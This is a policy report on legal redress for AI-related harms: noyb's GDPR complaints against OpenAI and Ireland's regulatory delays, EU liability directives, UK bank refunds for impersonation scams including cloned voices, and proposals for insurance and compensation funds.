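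noyb tried to keep Holmen's case out of Ireland. It complained only about OpenAI's American company, and argued that the Dublin office, which opened in September 2023, had no real say over the model. It had found 22 Dublin employees on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support. OpenAI had meanwhile told users that its Irish company would become legally responsible for the data of customers in the European Economic Area, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. If noyb had been right about who was in control, the one-stop shop would not have applied, and Datatilsynet could have decided the case itself.

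The argument does not seem to have worked. In the last entry in its case log, dated 30 June 2025, noyb describes Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, and nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The complaint about the date of birth has taken longer. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the group filed it in Austria on 29 April 2024. The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. An Irish complaint-handling unit took it up on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after filing, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

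### How long these complaints take

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts cross-border complaints but does not give their average duration. The commission has been the lead authority for 1,927 of them since 2018 and has concluded 1,519, leaving 408 open. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208. At that pace, it would need about two years to conclude the open complaints, even if it received no new ones.

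Most of the complaints it concludes end without a ruling. In 2025 it reported to the other authorities that 163 cross-border complaints had been resolved amicably, and it rejected or dismissed 34. If these are all among the 208, only 11 ended any other way. An amicable resolution may suit someone who wants a company to hand over a file, but it would suit Holmen less if he wants a public finding.

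noyb's own figures are worse, partly because it brings difficult cases against large companies. In May 2024 its pending cases at the Irish regulator had been open for an average of two years and eleven months, according to noyb's page on the regulator. The closed ones had taken an average of one year and four months. The first 20 cases in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list from October 2026, mostly concern Meta's and X's use of people's data for AI. Fourteen had been pending for more than two years, noyb had lost six, and it had won none.

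Some older cases took even longer. Ireland produced draft decisions on WhatsApp and Instagram 46 months after the complaints, according to EDRi's *Irish DPC burns taxpayer money over delay cases* (2022). Cases kept in Norway can also be slow. In October 2026 Datatilsynet fined Microsoft's advertising company Xandr 92 million crowns, or about €8.5 million, over a complaint that noyb filed in 2020.

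Regulators can also change a company's behaviour without a ruling. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, after regulators intervened in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice within weeks, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. Those changes reached millions of users, but none would have corrected what ChatGPT said about Holmen.

### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU responded to the delays with Regulation 2025/2518, which sets time limits for cross-border complaints. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. The new procedure covers only complaints lodged after that date, so it does not apply to Holmen's.

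The table combines the text published by the Council of the European Union (2025) with two law firms' summaries, Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* and Arthur Cox (2025).

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Local authority rejects an incomplete complaint | 2 weeks from receipt |
| Local authority sends a complete one to the lead authority | 6 weeks from receipt |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months from confirming that it is in charge |
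| Lead authority sends the others a draft decision | 15 months from confirming, or 12 in simple cases |
| Lead authority extends the 15 months in an exceptionally complex case | Once, by up to 12 months |
| Lead authority adopts the decision if nobody objects | 1 month after the period for objections |

If a woman in Oslo complains on 3 May 2027 and Ireland confirms that it is in charge as soon as the file arrives in mid-June, the draft decision would be due in mid-September 2028 and the final decision in mid-November, 18 months after she complained. The full extension would push the final decision to November 2029. Any dispute over which country should lead, or over the draft, would add more time.

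An authority that misses a deadline can still issue a valid decision. The complainant can sue the authority for inaction, and the judge must take the missed deadline into account. But she generally has to sue in the authority's own country, so a Norwegian challenging a delay by the Irish authority may need an Irish lawyer. If the lead authority also misses an extended deadline, another authority that had warned that action was urgent can take temporary measures in its own country.

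The regulation also lets authorities close a complaint early if it concerns individual rights, such as access or erasure, and the company shows that it has stopped the infringement. The complainant has four weeks to object. This would suit someone whose only problem was an unanswered request for her data. In a case like Holmen's, a company could say that the chatbot no longer repeats the falsehood, and the parties would again be arguing about what remains in the model. A complainant may be able to avoid early closure by relying on the general duty of accuracy instead, as noyb did for Holmen.

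noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation*, written during the negotiations, warned that the law would make procedures slower and more complex. Authorities reported an average of about eight months for all kinds of procedure, noyb said, although even a simple request for one's own data could take five years or more. Parliament had proposed three months for simple cases and nine for others. The final limits are much longer, and an authority that now takes eight months could treat 15 as normal. They should still help people with the slowest cases, who until now have had no fixed date after which to complain about the delay. From 2027 the European Data Protection Board must also publish the average duration of cross-border cases, so noyb's figures will no longer be the main evidence.

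### Suing for damages under data protection law

Holmen can seek compensation without waiting for Ireland to act. The GDPR lets people sue in their home courts for damage, including distress, and the company has to show that it was not responsible for the breach. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that claimants must prove actual damage, however slight, as well as a breach.

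Awards can be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for people who had merely lost control of their Facebook data. A false accusation of child murder is much worse, but Holmen asked the question himself, and there is no evidence that anyone else received the same answer before he made it public. He could probably prove distress but not a lost job or friend. If a court awarded him €3,000, his legal fees could easily exceed that.

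### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. It would have applied to fault-based claims, in which the claimant has to show that somebody broke a duty of care. It would have covered any harm that national law recognised, including discrimination and lost income.

Suppose an employer ignores its hiring software's instructions to check the results for bias, and the software rejects a qualified 55-year-old woman. Normally she would have to prove that the missing checks led to her rejection. Under the proposal, she would have had to show that the employer neglected the checks, that this probably influenced the software's result, and that the result caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the neglect caused the result unless the employer disproved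 it. The court could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, which include hiring software, and presumed a breach if they refused.

She would still have had to prove fault, and she might have had no case if the employer had followed the instructions. The directive would have helped most with evidence, a problem Derek Mobley's lawyers have worked on for years.

In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states. Some governments doubted that Europe needed the directive on top of its new product liability law. The Commission was also trying to cut regulation to help European companies compete. Axel Voss, the German member steering the proposal through Parliament, objected strongly. That same week, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European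 AI rules at a summit in Paris, but the Commission denied giving in to American pressure.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The new Product Liability Directive is still in place and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product, and it expressly covers software and AI systems, whether installed or used online. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. Older products remain under the 1985 law, but a substantially updated product can count as new, so a chatbot is unlikely to stay under the old rules for long.

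Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove fault. If a claimant has made a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
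- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Companies can try to rebut all these presumptions.

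The directive is also meant to give every claimant somebody to sue inside the EU. If the manufacturer is elsewhere, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. If there is neither, the claimant can ask a distributor to name a responsible company in the EU, and a distributor that doesn't do so within a month can itself be liable. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. Contract terms cannot exclude or limit liability, so a cap like the $100 one a Texas mother described in the Character.AI litigation would have no effect. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

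The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Holmen's distress would not count without a diagnosed illness. A fake nude image is also not covered unless the victim becomes ill.

### A chatbot injury and a rejected application

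Suppose a 15-year-old in Lyon starts using a companion chatbot in 2027. After months of conversations that encourage her not to eat, a doctor diagnoses an eating disorder, which satisfies the rule on damage. Her parents could sue the company's Irish subsidiary in France, because EU rules let people sue where the harm happened, and an Irish court would have to enforce the French judgment. They would avoid most of the trouble Jane Doe has had finding and serving ClothOff.

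Proving a defect would be the hard part. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product and that the law should not apply to the content of digital files. The company would argue that words had harmed the girl, as a book about dieting might. Her lawyers would reply that the design was defective because the chatbot had no proper age check and no response when a child described starving herself. Megan Garcia made a similar argument in Florida and got past the first stage, but no European court has yet decided how that argument applies to chatbots under the new law. The lawyers could ask for the girl's conversations and the company's safety tests, and if the company withheld them, the court would presume a defect. They might also rely on the AI Act's ban on systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in seriously harmful ways.

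The company could blame school, family or an earlier illness, and the directive does not stop it from demanding the girl's medical records. But she would start in a better position than an American claimant, since her lawyers could show that causation was likely and leave the company to disprove it. She would also need the company to stay solvent, because the directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims of bankrupt companies but does not require them to.

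The 55-year-old whom the hiring software rejected has lost a chance of a salary, which is a financial loss, and may have suffered discrimination. The directive covers neither, so her claim fails before a court considers whether the software was defective, and the presumptions and the disclosure rule don't help her.

A job applicant who suspects that an AI system discriminated against her would have to rely on employment law. EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer only after she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to tell a rejected applicant whether it had hired somebody else, though refusing to give any information could count against the employer. Data protection law may help her more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a person subject to an automated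 decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data. That explanation could give her the facts she needs, if the decision was automated enough to qualify and the employer answers.

### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let anyone, harmed or not, complain about a suspected breach to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks product safety. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. Complainants have fewer rights than Holmen, who can go to court if the data protection authority does nothing.

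The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation, such as an employer, uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main reasons for the decision were. The right would cover decisions that a person makes with the software's help, which data protection law often misses.

The right to an explanation also formally started in August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone those rules for hiring, credit and similar uses until 2 December 2027. A rejected applicant who asks for an explanation before then will probably hear that the right does not yet apply. The employer's duty to tell applicants that it uses such a system also starts on that date.

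### Claims by consumer groups

Since June 2023, EU law has required every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers to stop a practice, obtain compensation, or both. The law covers breaches of the GDPR, the product liability rules and the AI Act. These representative actions make small claims affordable in the same way American group claims do.

Countries can decide whether consumers must sign up or are included unless they opt out, but people living abroad must always sign up. In a sign-up system, the organisation first has to find the members, as Mobley's lawyers did. The loser generally pays the winner's costs, so a consumer group risks its own budget unless an outside funder covers those costs. noyb launched its first project of this kind in 2025, according to its annual report. Representative actions help job applicants less, because they are probably not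 consumers when they apply for work.

### Should Europe add more liability rules?

Technology trade associations argue that Europe already has enough rules, because a company that sells an AI system there must comply with the AI Act, the GDPR, strict product liability and each country's general negligence law. They say another directive would let governments add their own variations, give litigation funders more opportunities and expose trade secrets through disclosure. They expect the legal costs to be harder for a small European developer to bear than for Google. They also say nobody has shown that courts are turning away good claims because AI is involved.

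Consumer groups answer that the existing laws leave gaps where AI does much of its damage, in refused jobs, loans and benefits. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, thought the withdrawn proposal too weak because claimants still had to prove fault. It wanted companies to have to prove they were not responsible. It can also point out that a lack of court cases proves little when victims cannot see the evidence they need to sue.

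The claim that liability rules hold back AI is weaker than it sounds. In its 2022 proposal, the Commission cited a survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle. But these companies are potential buyers, and uncertainty about who pays for harm can deter them as much as a strict rule deters sellers. The industry has a better argument about timing, since courts have not yet applied the Product Liability Directive to an AI system and nobody knows how broadly judges will interpret it.

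But waiting will not help the rejected applicant, because even a generous reading of that directive would not cover discrimination. A short law could extend the directive's disclosure rule to discrimination claims over high-risk systems, along with its presumption against companies that withhold evidence. Companies that complied with the AI Act would already have most of the necessary records, and trade secrets could have the same protection as in product cases. Applicants would still have to show that they had probably suffered discrimination.

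On 21 October 2026, EU member states approved changes to the GDPR that noyb says would create massive loopholes for AI companies. The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the wider package.

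## Refunds by UK banks to victims of impersonation scams

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, usually within days, and then divide the cost among themselves. Under the European rules, by contrast, claimants still have to prove something before anyone pays them. The UK rules apply to any kind of deception, including a phone call in a relative's cloned voice or a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment.

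Victims of these scams make the payment themselves, which used to leave them with little claim on their bank. In 2018 Fiona Philipp sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after a fraudster persuaded her she was helping an investigation. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that her bank had no duty to refuse instructions she had clearly given. Banks that refunded victims under a voluntary code returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the Payment Systems Regulator. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, a transfer the customer approves.) Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. In 2023 Parliament told the regulator to make refunds compulsory.

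### What the rules require

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the rules, which cover transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the system behind most online transfers, and CHAPS, which people mainly use for large payments such as house purchases. Individuals, very small businesses and charities can claim.

The victim's bank decides the claim, normally within five business days. It can pause this deadline while it waits for information, but it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day. It must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can reject a claim that arrives more than 13 months after the last payment.

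A bank can also refuse to refund a customer who has acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which the regulator describes as "a significant degree of carelessness". Customers have to heed specific warnings, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it cannot shift that burden through its terms and conditions. If a customer was especially vulnerable to the scam, the bank cannot refuse a refund for gross negligence or deduct the excess.

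The firm that received the money pays half the refund because it provided the account the fraudster used. It can send evidence but does not decide the claim.

### A £6,000 call in a cloned voice

Suppose a retired woman in Leeds gets a call on Monday 2 November 2026 from someone who sounds like her grandson. The caller says he has crashed a hire car and gives her a garage's account details, and she transfers £6,000. That evening she rings her grandson, learns that he has been at work all day, and reports the payment to her bank.

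The bank has two hours to alert the firm that received the money, which may be able to freeze whatever is left. The bank then has until 9 November to decide whether to refund her. If it asks for her call records and she takes three days to find them, those days don't count toward the deadline, but the bank must still close the claim by 21 December. If her app showed only a general message about scams, ignoring it would probably not be gross negligence, because a warning has to address the particular payment.

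The victim gets £5,900, or £6,000 if the bank waives the excess. The receiving firm owes the bank £2,950 either way, so the bank would pay the extra £100 itself.

To sue instead, she would have to find the caller. English courts accept claims against "persons unknown" and can order a bank to disclose who holds an account, but she would probably need a lawyer. Even then, the account may belong to a student who let a stranger use it for £200. If she spends £8,000 on the case, has a 90% chance of winning and can collect 5% of the £6,000, she recovers £270 on average and ends up £7,730 worse off. If she claims from her bank instead, with a 90% chance of a refund, she recovers £5,310 on average for a few hours' effort.

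If the bank refuses, it has to give written reasons. She can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and decides what is fair and reasonable. If the Ombudsman rules against the bank, the bank cannot recover half from the receiving firm, because it has already closed the claim. Leaving aside the Ombudsman's fees, paying her at the start costs the bank £2,950, while refusing costs it £5,900 if she appeals and wins, and nothing otherwise. Refusing therefore costs the bank less on average only if the chance that she appeals and wins is below 50%.

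### The first eighteen months

Firms refunded £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. They rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. About 301,500 of the 438,300 claims qualified. Some of the others were disputes with genuine traders, which the rules exclude.

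Other measures give lower refund rates because they include losses the rules do not cover. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts payments abroad and losses by larger businesses in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Source | Share refunded | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator | 88% | Claims that qualify under the rules |
| Frontier Economics | 65%, up from 54% before the rules | All confirmed scams over Faster Payments, including many that do not qualify |
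| UK Finance | 61% in 2025 | All authorised scams, including payments abroad and by businesses |

Victims of impersonation scams get back a larger share of their losses than most scam victims. According to UK Finance, they lost £92.4 million in 2025 and got back 80% of it, while victims of investment scams got back 48%.

How much victims get back also depends on their bank. Frontier found that firms refunded between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses. Some of that range comes from poor record-keeping and from losses the rules do not cover, but firms also judge similar customers differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others refused none for that reason. Firms identified a vulnerable customer in 2% to 38% of claims. At four firms, Ombudsman complaints equalled 4% to 13% of claims, compared with 1% to 2% at most others.

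In a January 2025 survey that Frontier cites, only half of scam victims sought a refund, and only 24% of consumers knew about the rules. The Australian government could use its own records to return Robodebt payments, but a bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer reports it.

### Did the rules reduce fraud?

Frontier estimates that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments has been 21% lower since the rules began than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. UK Finance reports that losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. Both can be right because Frontier dates a scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the case, and investment scams may take 18 months to come to light. Many of the losses that UK Finance counted in 2025 probably came from scams that began before the rules did. In its reply to the evaluation,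 UK Finance (2026) said that payment dates also give an incomplete picture, since victims of recent scams may not yet have realised they were scammed. To allow for this, Frontier compared only scams reported within six months, so its estimate leaves out scams that took longer to report.

The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that they caused the fall is that the firms with the most to pay under them improved the most. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. However, some unusually high rates would probably have fallen anyway.

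Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier also ran a more pessimistic calculation, which assumed that the rules caused all the growth in scams abroad and that slowly reported scams fell as much as the others. The result was between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true figure is higher, because improving AI tools would probably have increased fraud if the rules hadn't existed.

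None of these estimates includes the cost to honest customers when a bank delays or blocks a genuine payment. The regulator had expected this cost to be £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments and that use of Faster Payments kept growing, but it had little evidence on this point. At £25 million, this cost would cancel out most of even the £29 million.

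### No separate count of AI scams

UK Finance records whether an authorised scam began online, by phone or text, or by email, and sorts it into one of eight types, none of which is for AI. The regulator's figures have no AI category either, so nobody knows how many refunds went to victims of cloned voices or fake videos. The call to the woman in Leeds doesn't fit any of the eight types neatly. Her bank would probably file it under "impersonation: other", which UK Finance describes as criminals claiming to represent an organisation.

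Losses to both kinds of impersonation scam were at their lowest since 2020, even though voice cloning had become easier. The warnings may be working, or fraudsters may be using AI more in investment scams, where losses rose 40% to a record £221.5 million. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic, so any count of cloned-voice scams would be rough, but it would still help banks and phone companies decide what to look for. Refunds should not depend on whether the voice was synthetic, because victims would then have to prove how the fraudster deceived them.

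### Payments abroad and cryptocurrency

The rules apply only if both accounts are in the UK, so Philipp's payments would still fall outside them today. Frontier estimates that personal customers' losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

Cryptocurrency creates a similar gap. Typically the victim moves money from her bank to an account in her own name at an exchange, then sends cryptocurrency to the fraudster. The rules do not cover the bank transfer because it went to her own account. Frontier estimates, roughly, by scaling up data from 13 firms, that scam payments to exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. These payments were already rising before the regulator finalised the rules, so the rules cannot explain all of the increase. Together, the two gaps came to about £213 million in 2025, not far short of the £249.6 million that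 firms refunded under the rules in the year to March 2026.

The rules also exclude larger companies. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. A British company of that size would have no right to a refund if the same thing happened in London. UK Finance reports that victims of "CEO fraud", in which criminals pose as a company's boss, got back only 20% of their losses.

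The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and decisions for May 2027. The consultation will cover claims that firms cannot settle within 35 days, guidance on customer caution, and payments between a person's own accounts. The regulator is also considering the 13-month deadline, which may shut out many victims of investment scams. The plan does not include refunds for payments abroad.

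### Do refunds make people careless?

The £100 excess exists because the regulator worried that people who expect refunds would take fewer precautions. Frontier found no sign of this. But the low refusal rate is weak evidence that customers are still careful, because banks said they found the carelessness exception hard to use even when they thought a customer had been reckless. A few firms also suspect that more customers are inventing scams, although they rejected only 0.5% of claims by value on that ground.

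Low awareness is a better reason to doubt the objection, since people cannot rely on a refund they have never heard of. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* also reports survey evidence from the regulator that refunded victims feel more vigilant afterwards. People may not act as cautiously as they say they do, though, and awareness could grow. Still, a refund does not undo the distress of being deceived, which most people would rather avoid even if they got their money back.

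### Should platforms and phone companies pay?

Banks have a stronger complaint that only they have to refund victims, even though UK Finance says 66% of cases start online and another 17% by phone or text. Its figures come from what victims tell their banks. Measured by value, scams that start online make up only 32% of losses, those by phone or text 28%, and those of unknown origin 24%. Banks would gain if others shared the bill, but they cannot remove a fake advert from a social network, and the network may have earned money from it.

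This is a reason to add payers without weakening the case for refunding the victim first. The woman in Leeds would still claim from her bank, and the bank could recover part of the money from a phone company that had ignored warnings about the caller's number. In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed a similar rule for online platforms. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks that had refunded the victims. Britain lacks the data to divide the cost fairly, but the regulator plans to publish a report on the platforms that fraudsters use most. Its December 2026 consultation is also due to cover collecting this data every year.

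### What other AI harms lack

Bank refunds work partly because a transfer leaves a record of the sum, the date and both accounts. Nobody has to put a price on the harm or investigate how the fraudster faked a voice. The firms that send and receive the payment are both regulated and can pay. Each also pays for scams that pass through its own accounts, so it saves money by preventing them.

Each of the other harms described so far lacks at least one of these features. A fake nude has no obvious price, and ClothOff's operators are hard to find. A rejected job applicant may never know that software was involved. The Character.AI families have to prove that a chatbot caused a death, and the company is bankrupt.

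Injuries from self-driving cars are a closer match to bank transfer scams, because the event is easy to identify and a solvent firm is already involved. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

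### Compulsory insurance

Several proposals would extend the approach used for cars to other AI systems. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law making operators of high-risk AI liable even when they were not at fault, and requiring them to carry insurance. Payments would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for serious non-physical harm that led to a financial loss. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed compulsory insurance for companies that train or deploy dangerous models, partly because a large enough accident could cost more than the company owns.

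Insurance would help most with the problem the Character.AI families now face. With enough cover, the family in the earlier example could have collected its full $5 million claim instead of $1 million. But it would still have to prove its claim, and the insurer would have as much reason as the company to dispute it.

Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. One fault in a chatbot used by millions could injure thousands of people, which makes the losses hard to spread. A legal minimum of, say, $50 million in cover would be manageable for OpenAI but could keep a small developer out of the market. That amount may be right for a companion app aimed at teenagers but excessive for a tool that summarises invoices. Insurance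 would not help people harmed by ClothOff, because its operators would not buy it.

### No-fault funds paid for by developers

A fund can compensate victims when the wrongdoer is uninsured or cannot be found. The European Parliament suggested one for harm caused by robots in 2017, and an expert group advising the Commission backed funds for victims of unidentified or uninsured wrongdoers in 2019. British motorists already pay for a similar scheme, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers and recovers the cost through a levy on insurers.

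The best-known fund financed by an industry's products is the American vaccine injury programme, which has operated since 1988. A tax on vaccines pays for it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If an injury listed in an official table appears within the specified time, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Contested cases can still take years.

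No such table exists for chatbots. A suicide after months of conversations can have many causes, so a fund would have to pay every family whose child had used the app or investigate each death. Investigating each death would repeat the Dutch scheme's delays. The vaccine programme also requires people to apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. A similar rule for chatbots would have delayed Megan Garcia's suit, which produced the first ruling on the app's design.

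Fake nude images are a better candidate for a compensation fund. The image itself is evidence of the harm, and a fixed payment would avoid arguments over how much the harm is worth. If 10,000 victims a year each received £2,000, the fund would need £20 million plus running costs, which is small next to the revenue of the companies that make image tools and run social networks. The fund would have to guard against people making fakes of themselves to claim the money, perhaps by requiring a police report, but that would deter victims like Riya, and the fund could not get any images taken down.

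The British results suggest charging each company for the harm linked to its own product. British banks pay for the scams that pass through their own accounts, while a flat levy would cost a careful company as much as a careless one. An image fund could charge xAI for pictures that Grok can be shown to have made, and spread only the cost of untraceable pictures across the industry. Companies with good safeguards would still pay for pictures made with ClothOff, and would have some reason to object.
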